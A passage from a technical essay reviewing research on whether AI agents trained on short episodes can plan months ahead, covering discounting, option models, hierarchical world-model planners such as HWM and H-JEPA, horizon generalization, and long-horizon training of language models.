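A developer might hope to keep an agent short-sighted by discounting future rewards steeply. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a reward 960 hours away keeps only 0.99^960, or about 0.00006, of its value. A finished program worth 10,000 points in six months would be worth less than one point today, so the agent would rather take one point now.

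Planning in months does not change this preference if the option models are correct. The model of a month-long option contains γ^160, so each month multiplies the value of whatever follows by about 0.20, and six months multiply it by about 0.00006. The agent does fewer calculations, but it gives month six the same small weight as a flat planner with the same discount.

The horizon becomes longer only if someone applies a new discount factor to each abstract step. At 0.99 per month, the reward keeps 94% of its value after six months, and the finished program counts for about 9,400 points. An engineer could make this change by accident, for example by reusing the constant 0.99 in a planner whose steps have become 160 times as long. The agent would then have different preferences, rather than a better way of pursuing the old ones.

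A discount therefore affects a system's motive to plan far ahead rather than its ability to do so. It also means that training barely rewards skill at arranging events six months away, which is the first premise of the short-episode argument in mathematical form. A language model that writes a six-line plan may not apply an explicit discount, so neither calculation describes it directly.

### Building a month out of days

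If the environment is a Markov decision process and the agent observes its state completely, short transitions determine long ones. For a fixed way of choosing actions, the probability of getting from state s to state s″ in two steps is the sum over every possible state in between:

$$P_2(s, s'') = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, P(s', s'')$$

Repeating this calculation gives the probabilities for 960 hours, although nobody has observed more than a single hour at a time.

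Sutton and colleagues use the same idea to learn models of options from fragments. After any primitive step that matches what an option would do, the option either ends in the new state or continues. If it continues, the agent uses the model's current prediction from that state as the option's eventual result. The agent can therefore correct the model after each such step, without waiting for the option to finish. In the four rooms, this method learned accurate models of eight exit options much faster than a method that waited. In another experiment, the agent learned the values of the exit options by taking only random single moves, without ever selecting an exit option.

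If the hospital project met the same conditions, episode length would not limit the agent's predictions. One condition is that the agent's experience covers all the relevant states. Sutton and colleagues' proof that their method learns the correct option values assumes that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly. If every one-day episode starts on the first day of a new project, the agent never sees the situations that arise in month five, so its episodes would have to begin at many different stages of the project.

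The method for learning from fragments also requires the option itself to be Markov, meaning that what the agent does next, and whether it stops, depends only on the current state. A hospital trial that ends after four weeks regardless of progress does not qualify, because the agent has to know how much time has passed. Options made out of other options are often not Markov either, even if each part is. For options that are not Markov, the only general approach Sutton and colleagues know of is to run them to the end many times.

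One way around this is to include the elapsed time and the current substep in the description of the state. "Week three of the trial, second round of interviews" then counts as a different state from "week one of the trial, first round of interviews". The agent can learn from fragments again, but it has more states to learn about. If it repeats one way of grouping from days up to months, it may therefore have to keep track of more information at each level.

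Slow changes are a smaller problem for chaining than they may seem, because many short records can reveal a slow trend if they measure the thing that is changing. Suppose the nurses' satisfaction, on a 100-point scale, falls by an average of 0.3 points a day but also swings randomly by about 5 points. Nobody could see the decline in a single day, but from 10,000 one-day records the agent could estimate the average daily change to within about 0.05 points. Over the project's 120 working days, this uncertainty adds up to 6 points, against a total fall of 36.

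Chaining fails when the records leave out something that connects an early decision to a late result. Suppose the agent buys a licence for a software component on the first day of the project, either a full licence or a cheaper trial. Both work the same way for 60 days. Then the trial licence expires, and the program stops. The agent's records show the day of the project and whether the program runs, but after the purchase they do not show which licence the agent has. In the training data, half the projects used each kind.

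Every one-day record is accurate. Before day 60, a program that runs today also runs tomorrow. In half of the projects, the record that begins on day 60 shows the program stopping by the next morning. The agent chains these records and concludes that the program has a 50% chance of running on day 61, whichever licence it buys. The true chance is 100% with the full licence and 0% with the trial licence.

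The agent's forecast is right on average but does not help it choose between the licences. Because they appear equally risky, it buys the cheaper one, and the program stops on the first day of month four, when the hospital trial is due to begin. A million more one-day records would not help, because none contains both the purchase and the failure. Two-week records would not help either. A system that learns its longer steps directly from recorded clips, as H-JEPA does, would need clips of about 60 days.

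The agent could also solve the problem with very little extra information. If every record listed the kind of licence, the records from day 60 would show that only trial licences expire, and chaining would give the right answer. An agent that keeps a file of its purchases, or reads the terms of the licence, does not need to run for 60 days to find this out. Other hidden facts are harder to record, such as a promise a manager made to a nurse in the corridor.

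### From the monthly plan to the day's work

The figure of 410,000 sequences holds only if the agent can fill in the details of whichever monthly plan it chooses. At the weekly level, it might discover that the hospital allows no staff training during month four. It would then have to go back and choose another monthly plan, perhaps several times.

Bacchus and Yang say that a hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every abstract plan for it has a detailed version. A planner with such a hierarchy never has to return to a higher level. Hierarchies often lack this property, so Bacchus and Yang also worked out what happens without it. In their model, each plan has B possible refinements at the next level down, and a planner can refine any given plan with probability p.

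Planning takes little search when p, the share of abstract plans that are workable, equals 1. It also takes little search when p is below 1/B, where B is the number of possible refinements of each plan, because bad plans then fail early. Between these values, many plans are faulty but the faults appear only after a lot of detailed work, and each additional level multiplies the extra search by roughly p × B. If a monthly plan has 100 possible refinements and half of all plans are workable, each level multiplies the extra search by about 50. In experiments with two planning programs, abstraction saved work only in hierarchies where most abstract plans were workable, and it sometimes made planning slower.

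They also found that a hierarchy usually performs better if plans are more likely to be refined successfully at the more detailed levels, since the planner then wastes less effort on plans that fail late. The hospital agent might benefit from this because it has practised planning hours and days. Its daily plans should usually work, so most failures would appear near the top, when it turns monthly plans into weekly ones.

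Even a hierarchy with the downward refinement property can produce plans that are far longer than necessary. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed problems in which a planner handles n yes-or-no facts, one at each level. In one order, it finds a plan of n steps. If each neighbouring pair of facts is swapped, every abstract plan still has a detailed version, but the final plan has 2^(n/2+1) − 2 steps. With 40 facts, that is 2,097,150 steps instead of 40. Two programs that build hierarchies automatically could not tell the good order from the bad one. These hierarchies simplify the description of the state, whereas options group steps over time. The hospital agent's plan does both, because "team hired" also omits most facts about the team.

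Marthi, Russell and Wolfe obtain the refinement guarantee by describing each abstract step with the set of all states that the agent could reach through some way of carrying it out. For example, "Hire a team" can end with five junior engineers, or with two senior ones and some money left over, so the set includes both outcomes. They call this description *angelic semantics* because the agent will eventually settle the uncertainty about which state results, and will do so in its own interest.

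The exact set can be hard to specify, so they approximate it from below and from above. The lower approximation contains only states the agent can definitely reach. The upper one contains every state it can reach, and possibly some it cannot. The agent works through the plan in order, starting each step from the states where the previous one could have ended. If the lower set at the end of the plan contains a goal state, some detailed version of the plan is sure to reach the goal, and the agent can commit to the plan. If even the upper set contains no goal state, the agent can reject the plan without working out any details. Otherwise, it has to examine the steps more closely.

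This guarantee covers only outcomes the agent controls. For example, the agent can choose whom to interview but not whether a candidate accepts an offer. The guarantee also requires correct descriptions. To put "five engineers hired" into the lower set, the agent must already know that a month is enough time to hire five engineers, and the method does not provide that knowledge.

An agent also doesn't have to follow an abstract plan exactly. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent travels to its goal by way of landmarks, and the best route that visits each landmark exactly takes 600 steps. If the agent can abandon an option as soon as another looks better, it cuts the corners and needs only 474 steps, while the best possible route takes 425. Sutton and colleagues proved that interrupting options this way never makes the expected result worse, as long as the agent's values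 are correct. Luo and colleagues' system goes further and carries out only the first primitive step of its chosen sequence before it plans again.

The hospital agent's six-month plan therefore has to meet a lower standard. If the agent revises the plan every week, the later lines mainly help it choose a good first month, and it can correct many of their details in time. It still needs to foresee anything it must act on early, like the licence that expires on day 60.

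### How far ahead to look with an inaccurate model

With an exact model, planning less far ahead saves computation but can make the plan worse. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, shows that the possible loss in quality depends on features of the rewards and of how the environment changes. In some problems, a planner can therefore ignore the distant future with little loss in quality.

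*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent has to estimate its model from data, a shorter planning horizon can lead to better decisions, even if the agent's real task has a long one. The paper shortens the horizon by planning with a lower discount factor than the task itself has. It uses learning theory to explain the result. A longer horizon gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Limiting the horizon works like limiting the complexity of a statistical model to keep it from fitting noise.

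Suppose all plans are equally good, but the agent's estimates of their value contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the agent compares the five possible plans for one month and picks the one with the highest estimate, it will overestimate that plan by about 12 points on average. If it compares all 15,625 plans for six months, it will overestimate its pick by about 40 points. Plans that share steps also share some of their errors, which makes the real difference smaller, but comparing more plans still gives the agent more chances to pick one it has overestimated.

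This result supports a modified version of the short-episode argument. An agent trained on one-day episodes may have a poor model of what happens over months, and it may then do better by planning a few weeks ahead and revising often. But the best planning horizon depends on the model's accuracy, and episode length matters only through its effect on that accuracy. Reading about a thousand other hospital projects could lengthen the horizon even if the agent's training episodes still lasted one day.

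The best horizon can also vary within one project. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how much error the model accumulates around each state and adjusts the planning horizon to match. In the experiments, it learned significantly more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. A hospital agent using such a method might plan months of programming at once, then plan only a week or two ahead once the nurses start using the program.

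## Experiments with learned planners in simulated tasks

The theory gives conditions under which short predictions combine into a good long plan. Experiments with robots, mazes and blocks show how well this works when a planner learns an imperfect world model from recordings. Some researchers have built planners with explicit levels, in which long steps guide short ones. Their results show whether abstract steps help and what kind of data a system needs to learn them. Others have trained agents to reach nearby goals and tested them on distant ones, which tests the short-episode argument more directly.

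### Planning with two sizes of step

HWM, the system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), has two levels, both trained on recordings without any reward. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. The low-level model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a primitive action. The high-level model predicts a state further ahead, using a short code that summarizes all the actions in between.

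The system first encodes a picture of the goal. The high-level planner then searches for a series of codes whose predicted result is closest to that goal. The first state on the predicted route becomes a subgoal, and the low-level planner searches for primitive actions that lead to it. The system carries out the beginning of this plan, takes a new image and plans again. Both models use the same latent space, so the low-level planner can compare its predictions directly with the subgoal.

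The advantage over a flat planner grew with the distance to the goal, both in PushT and in simulated mazes that the system had not seen before:

| Task | Distance to goal | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| PushT | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| PushT | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

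Giving the flat PushT planner a larger network did not close the gap with HWM, which also needed up to three times less computation. HWM's success rate still fell with distance, but its second level slowed the decline.

On a real robot arm, HWM picked up a cup and put it in the place shown in the goal picture in 70% of attempts, while the flat planner never succeeded. The task takes only seconds, but the arm must first move away from its position in the goal picture to fetch the cup. A planner that picks each move to make the scene look more like the goal picture can get stuck at that point. With a subgoal such as "hand at the cup", the detour counts as progress. The hospital project contains similar detours, since a month spent on hiring would not show as progress toward release on a chart of finished features.

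The same robot recordings allow a comparison between one long prediction and a chain of short ones. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model had to make up to 16 predictions in a row, while the high-level model made one. The chain was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single prediction was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds. This supports the idea that an abstract step can avoid some of the error that builds up in a chain. However, the high-level model was trained on stretches of up to four seconds, which contained many complete two-second steps. The hospital agent has no comparable training data for its long steps.

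How the system describes a long step also affects its plans. When the high-level planner used a list of all the primitive actions instead of the learned code, its success rate in the hardest mazes dropped from 83% to 37%. The list gave the planner far more combinations to search. On the robot, a hand-made summary that recorded only the hand's net movement also produced plans less like those of human operators, probably because it left out the detours. A monthly plan could fail in the same two ways, by listing too many details or by recording only the month's net result.

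### A different representation at each level

Zhang and colleagues' H-JEPA gives every level its own latent space. In its simulated tasks, a first-level prediction covers five primitive steps. Each higher level has a stride of two, so it takes every other state from the level below, encodes it again and merges the two actions in between into one code. The levels train together, and each learns to predict the next state in its own space. An extra term in the training objective keeps the encoders from giving every image the same encoding, which would make prediction trivial.

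Planning starts at the top level, as in HWM. That level searches for a sequence of codes that leads to the goal, and the first state it predicts becomes the subgoal for the level below. The subgoal exists only in the upper level's space, so the lower planner translates its predictions into that space before comparing them with the subgoal. This repeats at each lower level until the first level produces motor commands. The system then acts for ten primitive steps and plans again.

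Hierarchy helped most in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal about 82 primitive steps away:

| Levels | Primitive steps in the longest step | Planning depth at the top level | Shortest usable recording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 5 | 23 | 16 steps | 18% |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 31 steps | 39% |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 61 steps | 73% |
| 4 | 40 | 3 | 121 steps | 63% |

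All four planners initially planned a similar distance ahead. The flat planner's 23 predictions covered 115 primitive steps, and the three-level planner's five longest steps covered 100. Planning depth fell while the time covered stayed roughly the same, as the argument for abstract steps requires. The drop in success rate from three levels to four may be chance, because the rates are averages over three training runs, with standard errors of 3.5 percentage points for three levels and 7.7 for four.

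Zhang and colleagues tested whether a higher level helps by supplying useful subgoals or by providing a better measure of distance to the goal. They let a flat planner use the first level's predictions but measure distance in a higher level's space. With the three-level model, this gave at most 22%, compared with 73% for the full hierarchy. They also rebuilt HWM in their own software, with subgoals at every level but one shared representation. On AntMaze, three-level H-JEPA succeeded nearly twice as often as this version. Most of the gain therefore seems to require both subgoals and separate representations, at least in this maze.

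The higher levels in AntMaze kept the robot's position and lost much of the detail about its legs. In a typical recording, the body's movements varied about eight times as fast as its position. Over a 20-step prediction, the legs go through several movements while the robot moves only a short way along a corridor. Another task contained a moving dot that was irrelevant to the goal and jumped to a random place about every 35 steps. The higher levels lost the dot's position but still represented the agent's position accurately. Training each level to predict its own next state was enough to produce these results, without anyone specifying which facts to drop.

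A monthly model of the hospital project could similarly drop this afternoon's phone calls and keep the size of the team. But the easiest things to predict may not matter most. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with DROID, a collection of real robot recordings made in many different rooms. The room stays the same throughout a recording, so a network can predict it almost perfectly. The flat version of their system learned to represent the room and ignore the robot, and its plans were worthless. They solved the problem by also training the network to infer which action had occurred between two successive states. Without some training of this kind, a monthly model might describe the hospital's buildings and bed numbers very well but leave out the effects of the agent's own decisions.

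This sorting of fast and slow facts also did not appear in PushT or in Cube, a task in which a simulated arm picks up and places a cube. In both, everything the system needs to track changes at similar speeds. Subgoals still helped, but the higher levels' measures of distance gave no clear benefit. A project in which morale, code and staffing all change at about the same pace might also gain less from separate representations.

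### How recording length limited the number of levels

PushT was the one task where adding levels did not consistently help. Two levels did at least as well as one at every amount of computation, but three levels did badly even with the largest budget. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is the shortage of usable clips mentioned earlier. A three-level clip takes 61 primitive steps, so it can start at only a few points in an episode of about 125. As a result, the three-level model was trained on only 58% as many transitions as the flat model in each pass through the data. For the four-level model, the software set aside 125 steps per clip, so any episode shorter than average contributed nothing.

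This explanation also fits the rebuilt HWM, which got worse on PushT with three or more levels even though its levels share one representation. Both systems needed the same long clips, so the cause is probably the data rather than H-JEPA's separate latent spaces. This isn't certain, because every model made the same number of passes through the data, so models with fewer clips also made fewer updates. A cleaner test would cut AntMaze's 400-step episodes into 125-step pieces and retrain the same planners.

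The clip lengths follow a simple rule. With L levels, the longest step covers 5 × 2^(L−1) primitive steps, and a clip has to contain three of these steps plus the starting image:

$$\text{clip length} = 15 \times 2^{L-1} + 1$$

A fifth level would need clips of 241 steps, which fit into AntMaze's 400-step episodes, but a sixth would need clips of 481 steps, which are too long. For the hospital agent, learning a month-long step this way would require three-month recordings. The designers could shorten the recordings by training on one transition at a time, but each would still have to last a month.

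H-JEPA is weaker evidence for repeated abstraction than it first seems, because the researchers add each level themselves, choosing its stride and training it on longer clips. The same method works at several levels, as Christiano's log-scale argument would suggest, but the finished system has no procedure for adding another level by itself.

The tests also stay within the length of the training episodes:

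| Task | Training episode | Typical test distance | Test distance as share of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 400 steps | 75 steps | 19% |
| AntMaze | 400 steps | 82 steps | 21% |
| PushT | about 125 steps | 75 steps | 60% |
| Cube | 200 steps | 20 steps | 10% |

Half of the AntMaze recordings follow the "stitch" format of OGBench, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from recordings. In these recordings, the robot heads for goals four maze cells away, so a system has to join several trips to solve a longer task. But Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA on goals only three cells away. Their results show that a hierarchy makes better use of long recordings than a flat planner does, but not that it can plan beyond the end of an episode.

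### Learning a hundred-step jump from single steps

Models can sometimes learn to make long predictions from short clips. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, trained models to predict about a hundred steps ahead in a single jump, using recorded transitions of one step each. Their system starts with a set of learned skills, such as "go to this place" for any place in a maze. The jumpy model predicts where the agent will be after following a given skill for a while.

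The length of a jump is random. After each primitive step, the jump ends with probability 1 − γ and continues with probability γ. If γ is 0.99, the average jump lasts 100 steps. Suppose the agent is in state s, takes action a and then follows skill π. If the number of states is finite, the probability J(x | s, a) that the jump ends in state x satisfies

$$J(x \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{1}(x = s') + \gamma\,J(x \mid s',a')\Big]$$

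P gives the probability of each state s′ after one primitive step, and a′ is the skill's next action. The term 1(x = s′) equals 1 if s′ is the state x and 0 otherwise. With probability 1 − γ, the jump ends at s′. Otherwise it continues, and the model uses its own prediction from s′ for the rest. Each single-step record therefore corrects a prediction about the much longer jump. Sutton and colleagues' method for learning options from fragments is similar, but Farebrother and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks and continuous movement.

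A model that learns from its own predictions can also learn the errors in them, and earlier models of this kind developed systematic errors over long jumps. Farebrother and colleagues reduced these errors by generating predictions differently and adding a rule that makes jumps of different lengths agree. Under this rule, a prediction 200 steps ahead should match a shorter jump followed by a jump over the remaining time. In the largest maze, the rule reduced the error of 200-step predictions by 28% for one family of skills, and fewer predicted routes went through walls. The rule improved planning success by only about 5%, because the planner used jumps of 50 to 100 steps, which were already accurate enough.

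To make a plan, the system proposes many sequences of subgoals, predicts a jump for each one and picks the sequence with the best expected result. It then starts on the first subgoal and replans as it goes. On the longer tasks, this raised success by an average of 201% over a planner that used single actions and a one-step model with the same type of network. It also did 89% better than a method that picked only the best single skill, so good skills were not enough without a way to put them in order.

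The gains from planning depended heavily on the underlying skills. One set, learned by imitation, could move a single cube to its target 90% of the time but never completed the task with four cubes. It could already do most of the necessary steps but could not combine them, and adding planning raised its success on four cubes to 76%. Skills of the same type were much weaker in mazes, and in the largest maze planning raised their success only from 0% to 3%. A better set of skills went from 42% to 79% in that maze. By analogy, a six-line plan could enable an agent that is good at day-long jobs to complete a long project, but it would do little for an agent that often fails at the daily work.

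The training method is more relevant to the question of episode length than the success rates are. In principle, the jumpy model can learn from recordings cut into single steps, under the same conditions as chaining. But Farebrother and colleagues used OGBench's standard recordings, not the "stitch" ones, so the experiments do not test the complete system when every recording is short. They suggest using jumpy models in learned latent spaces as a next step. This could give a system like H-JEPA higher levels without requiring longer clips, although the errors from self-training might grow with each level.

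Some of the older evidence for hierarchy may have little to do with prediction. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues suggested that hierarchies can help an agent explore. An agent that commits to a distant subgoal gets further from its starting point than one that chooses every move separately, so it may find useful situations sooner. Exploration cannot explain the gains of HWM, H-JEPA or the jumpy planner, because these systems and their flat counterparts learned from existing recordings.

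Two other hierarchical methods, HIQL and SHARSA (Park and colleagues, 2023 and 2025), also learn from such recordings. Each trains one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them, so neither policy has to handle the whole task in primitive steps. With four cubes, Farebrother and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for HIQL and 9% for SHARSA. Their own planner reached 67% using skills similar to SHARSA's, which suggests that shortening the horizon helps only if the system also combines the shorter pieces well.

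### From nearby goals to distant ones

An agent may not need explicit levels to reach goals more distant than those it trained on. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. They call success at this *horizon generalization* and connect it to *planning invariance*, which means that an agent takes the same action when heading for a distant goal as when heading for a suitable waypoint on the way there. If the hospital agent is planning-invariant, it will do the same thing this morning whether someone asks it to release the program or only to get a team together.

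The theory starts from an estimate d(s, g) of how far goal g is from state s. The estimate may depend on direction, because undoing a step can be harder than taking it. It has to satisfy the triangle inequality for every waypoint w:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

If getting from a budget to a team takes 30 days and getting from a team to a prototype takes 40 more, the estimated time from budget to prototype can't exceed 70 days. A distance that meets this condition is a *quasimetric*. The agent always picks the action that leaves the smallest estimated distance to its goal.

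Myers and colleagues prove that if a planning-invariant agent acts optimally for every start and goal less than some distance c apart, it acts optimally for all starts and goals. A goal up to 2c away has a waypoint within distance c, which the agent already knows how to reach. Planning invariance means the agent chooses the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, so it can reach the goal too. The same reasoning then covers goals up to 4c away, then 8c, and so on.

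This result counts against the short-episode argument only under strict assumptions. The agent must act optimally for every nearby goal from every state it might need to pass through. Myers and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper that the guarantee fails if the best route leads through states outside the set the agent has mastered. As with chaining, the hospital agent would therefore need practice at every stage of a project, and its states would have to include hidden facts such as the kind of licence it bought.

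The experiments test how much of this holds when the assumptions are only roughly true. In a small maze, Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14% of all pairs of places appeared in the same walk. The researchers estimated distances from the walks, then shortened each estimate wherever a route through a third place was shorter, and repeated this until no estimate changed. With the corrected distances, the agent reached far goals almost as reliably as near ones. The goals were at most about 50 steps away, so the routes were no longer than the recorded walks. But random walks seldom cover much ground, and most of the tested routes combined places that the agent had never seen in the same walk.

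Neural networks generalized less well, and the results depended on their design. An agent whose network had the triangle inequality built in kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance to the goal doubled. One that used ordinary straight-line distance between latent states kept about 50%. In a separate test, agents were trained on ten-step walks in an S-shaped maze and then tested on goals more than 100 steps away. Again, some designs kept more of their success on distant goals than others. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing the short-episode argument, because each recorded walk covered less than a tenth of the distance to the goal.

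Myers and colleagues summarize the effect of doubling with a quantity they call *reach*, the area under the curve of success against distance, measured in units of the initial distance. If the agent keeps a fraction η of its success at each doubling, then in the worst case

$$\text{reach} = 1 + \frac{\eta}{1-2\eta} \quad \text{for } 0 < \eta < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the reach is infinite if η is 1/2 or more. An infinite reach sounds better than it is. Six months is about 180 times as long as a day, or roughly seven and a half doublings. An agent that always succeeds over a day and keeps half of its success at each doubling would succeed over six months about 0.6% of the time. One that keeps 80% would succeed about 19% of the time.

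Even this calculation assumes that each doubling costs the same fraction, and in harder tasks it didn't. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid on goals at most 10 metres away and then compared success at various distances with success at twice those distances:

| Task and network design | From 5 to 10 m | From 15 to 30 m | From 25 to 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
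| Four-legged robot, triangle inequality built in | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| Four-legged robot, standard design | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Humanoid, triangle inequality built in | 100% | 69% | 24% |
| Humanoid, standard design | 100% | 60% | 16% |

The percentages show how much of the success rate remained after the distance doubled. Up to 10 metres, the agents were within their training range. With the better design, the four-legged robot coped well at 30 metres, three times the training range, but lost most of its remaining success between 25 and 50 metres. A developer who tested it only at 30 metres would probably have expected it to do much better at 50 than it did. Training limited the distance to the goals, not the length of the episodes, so these tests bear only indirectly on the short-episode argument. They do show that tests a short way beyond the training range are a poor basis for predicting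 either success or failure much further out.

Planning invariance also affects how developers might look for long-range ability. In the small maze, the agent with corrected distances gained nothing from a planner that supplied waypoints, since it already acted as if it had one. Myers and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which agents that had planned while exploring did about as well without a planner afterwards. They suggest that a flat agent might get the benefits of hierarchy if researchers can find out what the hierarchy contributes. An agent could therefore pursue a distant goal competently without writing down a plan, and a developer who checked only for explicit long-range plans would miss this ability.

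### Small steps and visible facts

All of these tasks are short, and in most of them the planner can observe nearly everything it needs. A 75-step PushT task takes seven and a half seconds. H-JEPA's plans for the real robot recordings also cover about seven seconds, and the researchers compared them with a human operator's movements but did not execute them. H-JEPA's longest step covers 40 primitive steps, and the jumpy planner's jumps average up to 100. By comparison, the hospital agent would make 43,200 tool calls in a month at one call a minute.

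These simulated tasks are shorter than a hospital project, but the more important difference is probably that the planner can observe almost everything that matters. An image of PushT shows where the block is and which way it is turned. In AntMaze, the planner receives the robot's joint positions as well as an image, and the coloured floor shows where the robot is. Because so little is hidden, short records are enough to work out longer routes, as the theory of chaining predicts. In a hospital project, the planner has no image that shows whether a nurse is about to give up on the program.

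The researchers also chose the step sizes. Zhang and colleagues set each stride to two in the simulated tasks, Farebrother and colleagues set the average length of the jumps in advance, and HWM learned from waypoints at random or regular intervals. The hospital agent would have to decide for itself whether a hospital trial is one step or four, and when a team counts as hired.

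## Experiments with language models trained on short tasks

Unlike the planners in the simulated tasks, language models have learned from text that describes long projects. They can also keep working for far longer than they did in training, but that doesn't mean they are planning further ahead. For example, two hospital agents might both run for six months. One reads its notes each morning and does whatever looks most urgent. The other buys the full software licence on its first day, because it expects a trial licence to expire just as the hospital trial begins. Both run about 180 times as long as their training episodes, but only the second plans months ahead.

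The number of steps in a run is weak evidence about planning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but its only effects on the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may simply contain many mistakes. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business, runs can exceed 20 million tokens even though the decisions are simple. An experiment tests long-range planning more directly if a good early choice depends on something that happens much later.

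### The same decisions, repeated more often

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of task length by changing the number of actions a task required while keeping the rules for choosing the next action the same. In Sudoku, for example, they varied the number of empty cells. They also used web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's online note about the research, *horizon length*. They checked their results on a larger model with 4 billion parameters and on two commercial models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

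Increasing task length alone destabilized reinforcement learning, and training sometimes collapsed. One cause is that successes become rare. If a model fills each cell correctly 90% of the time and earns a reward only for a finished puzzle, it succeeds in 35% of attempts with ten empty cells but in only 1.5% with forty. The model then learns nothing from most attempts at the longer puzzle. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* explains that greater length also destabilizes training by making it harder to work out which decisions led to the result. When a forty-move attempt fails on its last move, training may penalize the 39 correct moves as well.

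*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual decisions, reports a related failure in which agents that received one score per long attempt sometimes settled into repetitive, safe behaviour. The survey adds that early decisions, such as the choice of a strategy, are especially hard to credit because their effects appear many turns later. Training the hospital agent on month-long episodes would raise the same problem.

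Kim and colleagues made training stable again by shortening the tasks in two ways. With macro-actions, the model fills several cells in one turn. With subgoals, it earns a reward for each part it completes, such as one three-by-three block. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that macro-actions worked better when the model chose how many cells to fill than when the number was fixed. Training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the tasks again, which is good evidence that length had caused the instability.

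Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on longer tasks they had not been trained on. WisPaper describes a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells that could still solve some with 45. Kim and colleagues call this horizon generalization, a term Myers and colleagues also used for agents that reach distant goals.

The Sudoku result requires less foresight than the name suggests. A correct digit stays correct whatever the model does next, so the model can finish a puzzle by finding one certain digit at a time. If it solves 80% of puzzles with 25 empty cells and its accuracy per cell stays the same, it should solve about 67% of those with 45. Rush Hour is a better test of planning, since moving one car can block another. Generalization also had a limit unrelated to length, since according to WisPaper, models did not learn to solve puzzles that required a technique absent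 from their training. Similarly, a hospital agent that has interviewed 25 nurses can probably interview 45, but this practice may not help it negotiate with a hospital board.

A macro-action is a small abstract step with an obvious result, since it only adds a few digits to the grid. Kim and colleagues' experiments show that abstract steps make learning easier, but they don't test whether a model can predict the result of a step longer than any it has seen.

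### How errors limit a long run

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps N that a system can complete with an overall success rate of s is

$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A system with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a run ten times as long without any change in planning depth. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measures this kind of long execution on a synthetic task, both in standard models and in models that reason before they answer.

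The formula doesn't hold if accuracy changes during the run or if one error makes others more likely. A wrong budget in its notes could mislead the hospital agent every morning until someone corrects the figure. Researchers can test whether a model fails because of its own earlier mistakes by replacing its history with a correct one and asking for the next action.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) includes such a test, again with Qwen3-1.7B. After training on examples of four-step workflows, the model completed every four-step task, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Its own earlier mistakes could not fully explain the drop, because even with a correct history, it chose the right action after the fourth step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% of the time in sixteen-step tasks. At 69% per step, the model would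 complete the last four steps of an eight-step task about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%.

The model's accuracy per step was perfect on four-step tasks, so anyone who had tested it only on those would have expected it to succeed at any length. Training directly on the longer tasks changed the results. However, longer workflows also gave the model more material to keep track of, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of the number of steps. A Sudoku grid, by contrast, always stays the same size and shows all the relevant information.

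In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a model had to insert items into a data structure repeatedly. Reinforcement learning on single insertions hardly improved its performance on long chains of insertions, while training on chains improved its performance on both. Each insertion started from the result of the previous one, so an early mistake could spoil every later step.

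Developers can build long training tasks out of short ones. *R-Horizon* (2025) does this by joining existing problems so that one depends on another. *h1* (2025) also chains short problems, and proves that in a simplified model, the number of attempts needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with their length, while starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them avoids this growth. This result supports Christiano's proposal to train on progressively longer tasks. It does not support the idea that short tasks are enough, because the proof assumes that success at each length depends partly on a factor that training on shorter chains cannot change.

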